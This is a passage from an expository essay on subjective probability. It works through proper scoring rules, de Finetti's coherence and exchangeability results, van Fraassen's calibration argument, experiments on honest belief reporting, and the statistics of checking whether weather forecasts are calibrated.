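Many other penalties are strictly proper. The best known, which Dawid credits to the statistician I. J. Good, is −log q if it rains and −log(1 − q) if it stays dry. Raising q slightly lowers the penalty by an amount proportional to 1/q if it rains and increases it by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − q) if it stays dry. Weighted by the forecaster's probabilities p and 1 − p, these changes balance when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only if q = p.

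The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. With natural logarithms, someone who reports a 0.99 probability of rain before a dry day gets a logarithmic penalty of 4.6, and someone who reports 0.999 gets 6.9. Their Brier penalties are almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. A report of 1 before a dry day gets a Brier penalty of 1 but an infinite logarithmic penalty, so the total logarithmic penalty stays infinite however accurate later reports are.

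The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster does better. Suppose it rains four days in a row, and a cautious forecaster reported a 0.5 probability of rain every day, while a bold one reported 0.99 on three days and 0.02 on the fourth. The cautious forecaster's Brier penalties total 1.00 and the bold one's 0.96, so the bold forecaster does better. Under the logarithmic rule the totals are 2.77 and 3.94, so the cautious forecaster does better. Whether one very bad miss should outweigh three near-perfect forecasts depends on what the forecasts are for, and propriety doesn't settle it.

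However, the choice of rule should not change the reported belief. Dawid notes that someone who gives different probabilities for the same event under two proper rules could have had a lower total penalty whether or not the event happened. Suppose a person reports 0.6 for rain under the Brier rule and 0.8 under the logarithmic rule. The two penalties add up to 0.383 if it rains and 1.969 if it stays dry. Reporting 0.74 under both rules would have reduced these totals to 0.369 and 1.895. We therefore have a reason to expect the two procedures to agree, as we do with a measuring rod and a light signal. A person whose answers differ has either made a mistake or wants something other than a small penalty.

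### Incoherent reports

De Finetti also used penalties to argue for coherence. Suppose someone reports 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. If it rains, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 0.52. If it stays dry, the two penalties swap and the total is the same. Reporting 0.5 for each would give a total penalty of 0.50 in either case, so the incoherent reports are worse whether or not it rains.

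Dawid explains this geometrically by plotting the two reports as a point on a graph, with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other. Rain corresponds to the point (1, 0) and a dry day to (0, 1), and the total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the reports to the point for the actual outcome. Coherent reports lie on the straight line between these two points. If the reports are off the line, moving them straight towards it brings them closer to both ends. In Dawid's example, reports of 0.8 and 0.4 move to 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers the total penalty from 0.20 to 0.18 if the event occurs and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it does not. Once the reports are on the line, moving them closer to one end takes them further from the other, so no other pair of reports has a lower penalty in both cases.

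As Seidenfeld and colleagues recount, de Finetti proved that this test agrees with the betting test for any finite set of events. Prices expose a person to a sure loss exactly when some other set of forecasts would have a smaller total penalty than those same numbers in every outcome. *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence* gives conditions under which the result also holds for strictly proper rules other than the Brier score.

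The penalty is less useful for detecting incoherent beliefs. Suppose someone believes in rain to degree 0.6 and in no rain to degree 0.5, and uses these numbers as weights when choosing a report q for rain. The weighted penalty is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.5q², which is smallest when q is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. By the same reasoning, the best report for no rain is about 0.45. The reports add up to 1 although the beliefs do not. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* therefore concludes that the procedure can measure coherent degrees of belief but not incoherent ones. Someone who sees coherent reports cannot tell whether the beliefs behind them were coherent.

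### The penalty after one outcome

If three forecasters report probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 1 for rain and it rains, their penalties are 0.16, 0.09 and zero, so the one who reported 1 did best on that day and the one who reported 0.6 did worst. Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event gives the same ranking, because a higher report never receives a larger penalty when it rains.

This ranking does not show that any of the numbers was correct. In the desert town where it rains one day in fifty, the forecaster who says 0.7 every morning gets a penalty of 0.09 on a wet day, while a careful rival who said 0.02 gets 0.96. Berkovitz objects to treating a single Brier penalty as a measure of how useful a probability was, partly because the best score always goes to an extreme forecast. He considers the penalty more informative when the forecast is for an event that recurs.

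Dawid compares the two purposes of a penalty to those of a penal code. Before the outcome, it gives people a reason to think carefully about their forecasts, and afterwards it rewards or punishes the forecasts they made. The derivation of propriety concerns the first purpose and works even if only one day is ever scored. De Finetti valued the second purpose too, and Berkovitz quotes his description of the Brier rule as "a thoroughly concrete measure of success". But in a 1962 passage that Dawid quotes, de Finetti maintained that "no fact can prove or disprove belief", although he was happy to let a comparison of probabilities with events influence his further judgement.

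### When a small penalty is not the aim

All these arguments assume that the person wants to minimize the expected penalty. But the Brier rule gives them little incentive to avoid small misreports. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.6 raises the expected penalty by only 0.01, so if a full penalty of 1 costs ten dollars, the misreport costs ten cents on average. The experimenter can raise the stakes, but then the person's attitude to risk begins to matter, as it did with bets.

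In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe an investor who pays an analyst 100 minus 100 times the Brier penalty. The analyst gives a project a 0.75 probability of success. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25, while a report of 0.5 earns 75 for certain. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will take the 75. Milder risk aversion distorts the report less. If the payment were all the analyst's money, and the analyst valued money by its logarithm, the best report would be about 0.66.

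One remedy is to adjust the payments to the person's attitude to risk, but the measurer must then know that attitude. Liu and Saona's rules assume that both parties know it. Liu and Saona also identify the rules that remain proper at every degree of risk aversion in the family they study. Apart from some leeway for reports of certainty, these rules either make payments that don't depend on the report or pay a fixed higher amount if the outcome the person called more likely occurs. Like the absolute penalty, such a rule can reveal only whether a degree of belief is above or below one half.

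De Finetti dealt with people's attitudes to risk by keeping the amounts of money small. Economists instead let the penalty determine the person's chance of winning a prize. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) describes a scheme in which the person wins a fixed prize if the penalty is smaller than a randomly drawn number. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a Brier penalty of 0.09 gives a 91 percent chance of winning. Because the only possible results are winning and not winning, anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize does best to report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

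Awarding prizes by rank brings back the strategic problem that de Finetti wanted to avoid. Suppose ten forecasters all believe in rain to degree 0.7, and a newspaper offers one prize for the smallest penalty on a single day, with ties broken by lot. If the other nine report 0.7, the tenth has one chance in ten of winning with an honest report. A report of 1 wins outright if it rains, which the forecaster thinks 70 percent likely. A report of 0 has a 30 percent chance of winning, although it raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.70. The Brier rule is still proper, but the newspaper rewards forecasters for beating each other rather than for keeping their penalties small. Scoring many days would weaken the temptation to misreport, though a contestant who is behind near the end would still have reason to gamble.

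Another difficulty is that forecasters can sometimes influence the outcome. The term p(1 − p) did not affect the incentive to report honestly because the report could not change it, but a person's actions sometimes can. For example, a student might answer a multiple-choice question and then state the probability that the answer is right, under a Brier penalty. If the student's best guess has a 60 percent chance of being right, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24. Choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0 guarantees a penalty of zero. In *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2025) study which questions allow an experimenter to reward honest reports without distorting the original choice.

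A forecaster's influence over events also undermines the penalty argument for coherence, as Seidenfeld and colleagues show. Reports of 0.6 for an event and 0.9 against it incur a penalty of 0.97 if the event happens and 0.37 if it does not. The coherent reports 0.35 and 0.65 incur smaller penalties either way, 0.845 and 0.245. But if making the incoherent reports would almost certainly prevent the event, and making the coherent ones would almost certainly bring it about, the forecaster should expect a penalty of about 0.37 from the incoherent pair and 0.845 from the coherent pair, and so has good reason to prefer incoherence. The betting argument still holds, because someone who buys tickets on both sides at prices of 0.6 and 0.9 loses 0.5 whatever happens and could have lost nothing by not betting.

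### Do people report honestly in practice?

Experimenters usually can't check a report against a belief, because the belief is what they are trying to find out. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by telling people the probability. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, told them how likely a random draw was to select the red one, and asked them to report that probability. A student who was told "eight in ten" and answered 70 percent had given a false report. The students could win eight dollars under the binarized rule.

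In one version of the experiment, students learned that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning and saw the exact chances attached to each report. Many still gave false reports, mostly too close to 50 percent. When the experimenters withheld the exact chances, false reports were much rarer and had no systematic bias. In another version, students learned the chances gradually from feedback after each round, and false reports became more common as they did. The working paper *Belief Elicitation* (2020), by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, reports an error rate above 40 percent with full information and finds that only 15 percent of participants consistently reported the truth. A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards 50 percent, though it uses the same data.

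When the true chance of red is 80 percent, an honest report wins 96 percent of the time if the urn is red and 36 percent if it is blue. Reporting 70 percent changes these figures to 91 and 51. A student who compares them sees a gain of 15 points if the urn is blue and a loss of 5 if it is red, but may not notice that red is four times as likely. The false report lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84 to 83 percent. A calculator that combined the two figures removed the tendency to report closer to 50 percent and reduced the number of false reports, but many remained. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain only part of the misreporting.

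This distortion can change research findings. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants did not see the numerical incentives, men were more overconfident than women, and this helped explain the difference in entry, as in the original study. When participants saw the incentives, the gap in reported confidence disappeared.

Other evidence favours proper rules. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and improper ones did better than no incentives. Hossain and Okui found that their method brought reports closer to the true probabilities. But the advantage may not hold in every setting. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule, and another method that in theory rewards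 honest reports, with asking people without paying them for accuracy. Both paid methods took significantly more mental effort, and a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, reports that their theoretical benefits did not always produce better data.

If a forecaster understands the Brier rule and has no other stake in the weather, a reported 70 percent is good evidence of a belief near 70 percent. With members of the public, it may be better to leave out the table of penalties and just tell them that an honest answer is in their interest. The strongest evidence for that advice comes from urn experiments, in which the experimenters knew the right answer. They would not know what the honest answer was if someone gave a probability for next year's harvest.

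## What a degree of belief implies about frequencies

A 70 percent forecast of rain seems to imply something about how often it will rain. The simplest proposal is to define probability as long-run frequency, so that "probability 0.7" means "70 percent of the time in the long run". We could then find a probability from a long enough record of the weather, without using bets or penalties.

### Why the long run cannot define probability

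Schwarz (2025) points out in *De Finetti's Gambit* that if a probability were the share of successes in the actual series, it would be logically impossible to toss a fair coin an odd number of times.

Von Mises avoided this by defining probability as the limit of the frequency in an endless series. But a limit doesn't restrict any finite part of the series. A series could begin with a million dry days even if the share of wet days eventually settles at 0.7. If exactly 700,000 of the first million days were wet, the share could still settle at 0.2, or never settle. No finite record could therefore confirm the limit or rule it out. Von Mises's comparison with geometry doesn't help much, because a surveyor can measure how far a fence departs from a straight line, but the definition doesn't specify how far the frequency in 1,000 days may depart from its limit.

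The law of large numbers seems to show what frequency a degree of belief implies. Suppose that rain has probability 0.7 on each of n days and that the days are independent, meaning that the results on some days don't alter the probabilities for the others. The expected share of wet days is 0.7, and its standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3/n), or about 0.046 for 100 days and 0.0046 for 10,000. Over 100 days, the share has a probability of about 0.98 of falling between 60 and 80 percent. Over 10,000 days, it has a probability above 0.9999 of falling between 68 and 72 percent.

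Those conclusions are themselves about probabilities. A hundred dry days in a row are still possible, with a probability of 0.3 to the power of 100. D'Agostini, in *Probability, Propensity and Probability of Propensities (and of Probabilities)*, complains that people misread the theorem as a limit in the calculus sense, when it only makes a frequency far from 0.7 highly improbable. Anyone who uses the theorem to explain what "probability 0.7" means must then explain what "probability 0.98" means. Appealing to a second long run of many hundred-day periods raises the same question. The assumption of independence is also a statement about probabilities.

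A stronger version of the law gives probability 1 to the event that the frequency converges to 0.7. This is still a statement about probability, and it depends on countable additivity, a rule for infinitely many events that de Finetti refused to adopt as an axiom. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, report his example from 1930. He considered only endless series of 0s and 1s that contain nothing but 0s after some point. He spread the probability evenly over the series whose last 1 comes within the first n places, then let n grow without end. In the limit, any finite group of places behaves like tosses of a fair coin, so the frequency of 1s in any large number of tosses is probably near one half. Yet in every one of these series the frequency converges to 0. Without countable additivity, probabilities for finite numbers of tosses do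 not determine what happens in an endless series, and nobody can observe an endless series to find out.

De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, compared attempts to get probability from frequencies alone to attempts to build a perpetual motion machine. Among these attempts he included Cournot's principle, which treats events of very small probability as ones that will not happen. He thought each author could find the gap in another's construction without seeing that any such construction must have one.

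### From a belief to an expected frequency

Even if frequencies can't define a person's degrees of belief, those beliefs determine what frequency the person should expect. Someone whose degree of belief in rain is 0.7 for each of the next ten days must, to be coherent, expect seven wet days, because the expected number is the sum of the ten probabilities. This is true whether or not the person regards the days as independent.

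But an expected share is an average, and the person may be certain that the actual share will differ from it. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a band of rain will either sit over the town for all ten days or miss it, and gives 0.7 to the first possibility. The expected share of wet days is 0.7, but the forecaster is certain that the actual share will be 0 or 1. Which frequencies a person finds likely also depends on how learning the weather on some days would change their probabilities for the others.

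A forecaster who treats the days as independent, each with a 0.7 probability of rain, is confident that it will rain on about 70 percent of days in the long run but can't use past weather to revise later forecasts. After a hundred dry days, the forecaster still gives rain the next day a probability of 0.7, though most people would have changed their minds well before then.

Statisticians usually handle this by assuming that the trials are independent, with a constant but unknown probability that the results help to estimate. De Finetti could make no sense of this description. If a probability is a degree of belief, it is a person's own opinion, and he held that people cannot be ignorant of their own opinions. The trials are also not independent for someone learning from them, since each result changes that person's probability for the next.

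### Exchangeability

De Finetti replaced the unknown constant probability with a judgement that the order of successes and failures doesn't matter. A person regards a series as exchangeable if, for any number of trials, all sequences with the same number of successes have the same probability. Over three days, for example, wet-wet-dry, wet-dry-wet and dry-wet-wet must be equally probable. The person can still think two wet days in three more likely than one, or less likely.

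D'Agostini describes a box of five balls, of which any number from none to five may be white. If each ball is put back after it is drawn, the draws are exchangeable but not independent. When the six possibilities are equally likely, the probability of white is 1/2 on every draw. The probability of two whites in a row is 11/30, well above the 1/4 for independent draws, because a white ball on the first draw makes the boxes with more white balls more probable. White followed by black has the same probability as black followed by white, 4/30.

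The French mathematician Jules Haag described such series at a congress in Toronto in 1924, but his proof of the main theorem was incomplete. Cifarelli and Regazzini report that de Finetti reached the idea independently and presented his results in Bologna in 1928.

His representation theorem applies to a series that a person regards as exchangeable however far it continues. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. It is as if someone had picked a coin at random from a collection with different biases and then tossed it repeatedly. In symbols, the probability of any particular sequence of n results with r successes is

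P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(θ).

Here θ is a possible bias, between 0 and 1, and θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ is the probability of the sequence if the coin has that bias. F describes how much weight each bias gets, and the integral is the weighted average of these probabilities. For the box, F puts a weight of 1/6 on each of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

Schwarz sketches a proof that uses little more than counting. It treats the n results as the start of a much longer series of N. If the person knew how many successes the long series contained, exchangeability would make every order equally likely, and the first n results would be like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls. When N is large, drawing with replacement gives nearly the same probabilities. With seven white balls in ten, the probability of drawing two whites is 0.467 without replacement and 0.490 with it. With 700 in 1,000,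 the probability without replacement rises to 0.4898. So as N grows, the probability of the n results approaches a mixture of independent tosses, weighted by the person's own probabilities for the share of successes in the long series.

The series must be able to continue. Suppose a bag holds one white and one black ball, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. The orders white-black and black-white each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of biased coins can give white a probability of 1/2 on each draw and never give two whites.

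In this theorem, F comes from the person's beliefs about results and describes what the person expects the frequency to be over a very long series, so θ doesn't have to be a true probability that the coin has. According to *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti rejected the idea that personal probabilities are guesses at objective ones.

Schwarz gives a good reason to take this seriously. If a coin's chance of heads were a basic physical fact, separate from how the coin lands, any chance strictly between 0 and 1 would be compatible with any results. It would then be puzzling why equal numbers of heads and tails should make anyone confident that the chance is near one half. For de Finetti this confidence follows from the judgement that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, which leaves the question of why anyone should make that judgement.

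The view is also awkward for science, because textbooks give a half-life for radium-227 and most physicists would call that a fact about radium. Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, raises the same problem for a uranium isotope and a carefully balanced die, and says that Ramsey allowed a separate, objective kind of probability in such cases. De Finetti allowed no such kind, and Schwarz thinks this strict position would require a radical revision of how scientists think. Schwarz prefers a milder version in which people can have real beliefs about chances, and be wrong about them, so long as rational beliefs about chances reduce to beliefs about results.

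### How frequencies guide belief

After seeing r successes in n trials, a person with an exchangeable opinion multiplies the weight of each θ by θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The new average of θ is the person's probability of success on the next trial.

Suppose the person starts with equal weight on every θ from 0 to 1. Before two trials, the probabilities of zero, one and two successes are 1/3 each. A single success can come on either trial, and each of these two orders has probability 1/6. If the first trial succeeds, the probability that the second will too is 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3. In general, after r successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (r + 1)/(n + 2), a formula the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous as the rule of succession.

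Someone with a firmer opinion might use (r + 50)/(n + 100) instead. This person initially puts most of the weight on values of θ between 0.4 and 0.6, and makes the same forecasts as someone who began with the uniform opinion and has already seen 49 successes in 98 trials.

| Results so far | Uniform start: (r + 1)/(n + 2) | Firmer start: (r + 50)/(n + 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
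| 7 successes in 10 | 0.667 | 0.518 |
| 70 successes in 100 | 0.696 | 0.600 |
| 700 successes in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.682 |

The two people disagree considerably after ten trials, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and they nearly agree after a thousand. Their first forecasts are identical, so a single betting quotient can't show how their beliefs differ. A ticket that pays if both of the first two trials succeed can, because it is worth about 0.33 to one of them and 0.25 to the other.

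De Finetti proved that anyone with an exchangeable opinion must be nearly sure, before the series begins, that after enough trials their forecasts will be close to the observed frequency. This assurance follows from the person's own opinion, and the forecasts may still turn out to be far from the frequency. Someone who is certain that a box holds five balls will forecast white with probability 0.600 after 700 whites in 1,000 draws, because they gave a 0.7 share of white balls zero probability at the start and 0.6 fits the results much better than 0.8. Before the draws, this person considered such a frequency extremely unlikely. If the box really does hold five balls, 0.6 is a better forecast than 0.7, but if it holds ten, the person's forecasts will continue to be wrong.

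De Finetti held that starting with a uniform distribution is different from having no opinion, just as not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees. The temperature called zero also depends on whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit, and he saw a similar arbitrariness in spreading probability evenly.

### When the order matters

Suppose twenty coin tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. Both formulas give heads a probability of exactly 0.5 on the next toss, as they would after any twenty tosses with ten heads, in any order. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, thinks this is the wrong answer, because anyone who sees the alternating series should suspect that heads comes next.

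If the alternation continues, the person never learns the pattern. After an odd number of tosses, heads has come up one more time than tails, so the formulas give heads a probability slightly above one half, even though the next toss will be tails. The overall frequency of heads approaches one half, in line with the forecasts, but someone who noticed the pattern could have predicted every toss correctly.

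A person can avoid this by giving the pattern some probability from the start. Suppose they give 1 percent to strict alternation beginning with heads and 99 percent to the uniform exchangeable opinion. After six alternating tosses, the probability of alternation is about 59 percent, and the forecast for heads on the seventh toss is 0.79. After twenty, the person is practically certain of the pattern. This mixed opinion is not exchangeable, because three heads and three tails were initially more probable in alternating order, starting with heads, than in any other order.

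De Finetti also proposed a weaker judgement, partial exchangeability, in which a person sorts the trials into several series and ignores the order only within each. Later writers extended the idea to changes from one result to the next, ignoring the order in which those changes occur. A person could then keep separate counts for tosses that follow heads and tosses that follow tails. In the twenty alternating tosses, nine tosses followed tails and all were heads, so the rule of succession gives heads a probability of 10/11 on the next toss. These counts would help little with a coin that repeats heads, heads, tails, because half the tosses after heads would be heads and half tails. Schwarz argues that a rational person should leave room for so many possible patterns that no symmetry of this kind holds exactly.

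He also suggests why people might rely on such symmetries anyway. Fifty tosses can produce more than a quadrillion sequences, and nobody could remember a separate probability for each. A person with an opinion like either of those in the table needs to remember only two numbers and add 1 to one of them after each toss.

### Calibration in the place of truth

Whether or not it rains tomorrow, a degree of belief of 0.7 that it will rain is neither true nor false, unlike a full belief. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, proposed that calibration should play the part for degrees of belief that truth plays for full beliefs. He wanted to show, without appealing to bets, that someone who takes probabilities from frequencies has a reason to obey the rules of probability.

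People can give inconsistent probabilities when they take frequencies from different groups of cases. In van Fraassen's example, someone in Toronto is asked about the chance of any precipitation today and consults an almanac, which gives about one day in five. When asked next about snow, the same person looks out at a cold, overcast December sky and says one in three. Each answer may be a fair estimate of some frequency, but snow is a kind of precipitation and can't be more probable than precipitation.

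Van Fraassen distinguished whether an attitude is reasonable, which people can judge at the time, from whether events vindicate it. Going to the theatre may be a reasonable decision, given the reviews, and still turn out badly. But if a decision could not possibly turn out well, it is unreasonable from the start. The sure-loss argument applies this test to bets. Van Fraassen applied it to calibration, without trying to lay down rules for choosing the right group. He counted a set of probabilities as unreasonable if no possible series of similar cases could bring the frequencies as close to them as one likes.

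He had to check each kind of event separately. Suppose that on each of 100 days a forecaster gives 0.3 to rain, 0.5 to rain or snow, and 0.3 to rain, snow or hail. It never rains, it snows on 50 days and it hails on 10 others. If we pool the 200 forecasts of 0.3, 60 come true, or 30 percent. The record looks perfect, although the forecaster has given less probability to "rain, snow or hail" than to "rain or snow".

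If we keep the events apart, the addition rule follows from counting. Suppose someone gives 0.2 to rain all day, 0.3 to dry weather all day, and 0.6 to one or the other. In any series of days, the number of days that are one or the other is the number of all-rain days plus the number of all-dry days, so if the first two frequencies are 0.2 and 0.3, the third must be 0.5. Whatever the weather, the differences between the three forecasts and the actual frequencies add up to at least 0.1, so at least one of them is 0.033 or more. If the last forecast were 0.5, ten days would be enough for a perfect match, with two rainy all day, three dry all day and five mixed. Van Fraassen proved the general result that a person's probabilities pass his test if and only if they obey the probability rules for finite numbers of events.

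The argument depends on which cases count as similar. Van Fraassen treated two days as alike if the person gives the same probabilities to everything about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011), defenders of calibration arguments generally make similarity part of the person's outlook rather than claim there is one correct way to group cases. This avoids the choice that troubled the frequency theorists, but it also makes the test very easy to pass. The forecaster in the desert who announces a 70 percent chance of rain every morning passes, even though it actually rains there on only 2 percent of days, because we can imagine a long series of days of which 70 percent are wet.

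One may also doubt that the mere possibility of perfect calibration is worth so much. Someone who gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.51 in the example above can never be perfectly calibrated, but in a favourable series all three errors could be as small as 0.0034. The desert forecaster could in principle be perfectly calibrated but is actually wrong by 0.68. If calibration matters because it makes beliefs fit the world, the first person does far better.

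The comparison with truth is also imperfect. Suppose one day is wet and the next dry. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.5 on both days is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 0.9 and then 0.1 is not, because the frequency of rain was 1 when the forecast was 0.9 and 0 when it was 0.1. Yet the second forecaster was closer to the truth on both days. Van Fraassen recognised that forecasters should also aim to be informative, and compared this with wanting scientific theories to be bold as well as true. But a bold theory can be entirely true, whereas in this example moving each forecast closer to the truth made the calibration worse.

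### Can exchangeability be tested?

Neither de Finetti's theorem nor van Fraassen's requires the actual weather to match anybody's forecasts. But exchangeability implies that, given the number of successes, every order is equally likely, whatever F may be. An observer can therefore compare this implication with a record without knowing the person's starting opinion.

Suppose 50 days out of 100 are wet. Someone who regards the days as exchangeable should expect about 50 changes between wet and dry from one day to the next. If the record shows only 30, because wet weather tends to last, the probability of so few changes under exchangeability is below 1 in 10,000. Under Cournot's principle, such a small probability is evidence against exchangeability, but de Finetti denied that a small probability can ever count against an opinion.

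The observer also has to decide in advance to count changes, because after the tosses someone could always write down a rule that fits the order that came up. Twenty tosses with ten heads have 184,756 possible orders. Only two of them alternate strictly, but any particular jumbled order is just as improbable as either of those two.

A person whose opinion about a series of tosses is completely exchangeable will not abandon exchangeability because of the results. After twenty alternating tosses, this person still regards every order of the remaining tosses as equally likely, given the number of heads, and coherence doesn't require them to change that view. Someone who initially gave alternation a 1 percent chance will have abandoned exchangeability by then.

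## Comparing a record of forecasts with what happened

One day's weather is not enough to test whether 70 percent was a good number. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, point out that we can assess the calibration of a collection of forecasts as a whole, but not of a single forecast, because there is only one outcome to compare it with. In practice, this means counting how often the forecasts came true, which can be done wrongly in several ways.

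### Keeping the record

The forecaster and the checker first have to agree on what counts as rain, where and when. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) describes a questionnaire given to almost 700 forecasters at the US National Weather Service. Only 40 percent preferred the official meaning of a rain probability, the average probability of measurable rain at a point in the forecast area. Another 36 percent preferred the probability of rain somewhere in the area, and about 15 percent preferred the share of the area expected to get wet.

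How well calibrated forecasts appear can depend heavily on what counts as rain. Around St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73, the average gauge recorded rain in 23 percent of twelve-hour periods, but at least one of twenty gauges did so in 33 percent. Forecasts of 0.23 for every period would have looked perfectly calibrated if judged by the average gauge, but much too low if rain at any gauge counted.

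The checker also needs every forecast. Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts of 0.7 and only 49 come true. If 30 of the 51 failures are missing from the record, it will show 49 successes in 70 forecasts, or 70 percent. Throwing out questions as "unclear" after the answers are known can have the same effect.

The checker then sorts the forecasts by stated probability and works out how often the event happened in each group. A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated record, all the points lie on the diagonal. If they lie below it on the left and above it on the right, the forecaster was too cautious, because events called unlikely happened less often than forecast and events called likely happened more often. An overconfident forecaster produces the opposite pattern.

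The St. Louis forecasters could use only thirteen values, so their forecasts were already grouped. If someone says 0.68 one day and 0.71 the next, the checker has to pool nearby numbers. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the two usual ways to do this, using groups that cover equal ranges of probability or groups that contain equal numbers of forecasts. *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) reports that most of the literature favours groups with roughly equal margins of error.

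*Calibrate* (2022) warns that opposite errors can cancel in a wide group. For example, if 40 of 50 forecasts of 0.6 come true, and 30 of 50 forecasts of 0.8, the pooled group's average forecast of 0.7 matches its frequency of 70 percent. Narrow groups avoid this but contain fewer forecasts, so luck affects their frequencies more. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore recommends adjusting the number of groups to the problem. It seems wise to choose the number before seeing the results, since a checker who tries several groupings can pick the most flattering one.

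### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster has given 100 independent forecasts of 0.7 and is perfectly calibrated. The expected number of successes is 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. About 95 percent of the time, the count will be within 1.96 standard deviations of 70, or between about 61 and 79.

Now suppose that the event actually happens 75 percent of the time when the forecaster says 0.7. With 100 forecasts, the count has only about a 15 percent chance of falling outside the range from 61 to 79, so the checker will usually miss the error. To have an 80 percent chance of catching it, while wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster only 5 percent of the time, the checker needs

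n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05]²,

or about 640 forecasts. The 0.84 is the number of standard deviations that gives the 80 percent chance. If the true frequency were 80 percent, about 150 forecasts would be enough, because doubling the size of the error cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter.

One person can take years to make enough forecasts for a reliable comparison. Someone who makes one forecast a day, using the eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 equally often, will forecast 0.7 about 33 times a year. In one year, anything from 18 to 28 successes would be ordinary, and collecting 640 forecasts of 0.7 would take 19 years. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) plotted rain forecasts from Great Falls, Montana, and from Seattle. The points looked far from the diagonal, but they cautioned that many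 of the points came from few forecasts.

One remedy is to show on the diagram how far luck alone could move the points. The checker assumes that the stated probabilities are right, uses them to simulate the outcomes, and recomputes the frequencies. Repeating this many times gives a band around the diagonal within which a calibrated forecaster's points would usually lie. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses 1,000 simulations to draw 90 percent bands for two related kinds of diagram. With nine independent groups and a 95 percent range for each, even a calibrated forecaster has about a 37 percent chance of at least one point falling outside its range.

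### Results that come in clusters

The arithmetic above assumes independent forecasts. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives each of ten towns a 0.7 probability of rain on each of ten days, and that the towns always have the same weather. The 100 forecasts then have only ten separate results. If the forecasts were independent, rain in only 50 of the 100 cases would be strong evidence that the forecaster was poorly calibrated. Here it means only that five of the ten days were wet, which has a probability of about 10 percent for a calibrated forecaster.

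Different towns can have nearly the same weather. In Winkler and Murphy's experiment, all twenty gauges agreed in 77.7 percent of the periods, so checking a forecast against twenty gauges gave much less evidence than checking twenty forecasts made weeks apart. The forecasters also forecast the next three periods each time, so they covered most periods three times and produced 771 sets of forecasts for only 265 periods.

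Repeated forecasts of the same event allow a different test. Suppose a forecaster says on Wednesday that the chance of rain on Friday is 0.3, but already expects to say 0.5 on Thursday. The forecaster should have used the reason for expecting 0.5 to give that number on Wednesday. Wilkinson and Ferro show that if a series of forecasts of one event is calibrated, and each forecast takes account of the earlier ones, then the next forecast must on average equal the present one. They base a statistical test on this result, using many such series.

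### Calibration is not knowledge

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Ben forecasts a 0.3 probability of rain every day. Clara forecasts 0.1 on 50 days, of which 5 are wet, and 0.5 on the other 50, of which 25 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Clara can tell in advance which days are more likely to be wet.

The Brier penalty reflects the difference. Ben's average penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. Clara's penalties total 4.5 for the days when she said 0.1 and 12.5 for the days when she said 0.5, so her average over the 100 days is 0.17.

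To see where the difference comes from, take a group of forecasts that all gave the probability q, and let f be the share that came true. The average penalty for the group is

f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = (q − f)² + f(1 − f).

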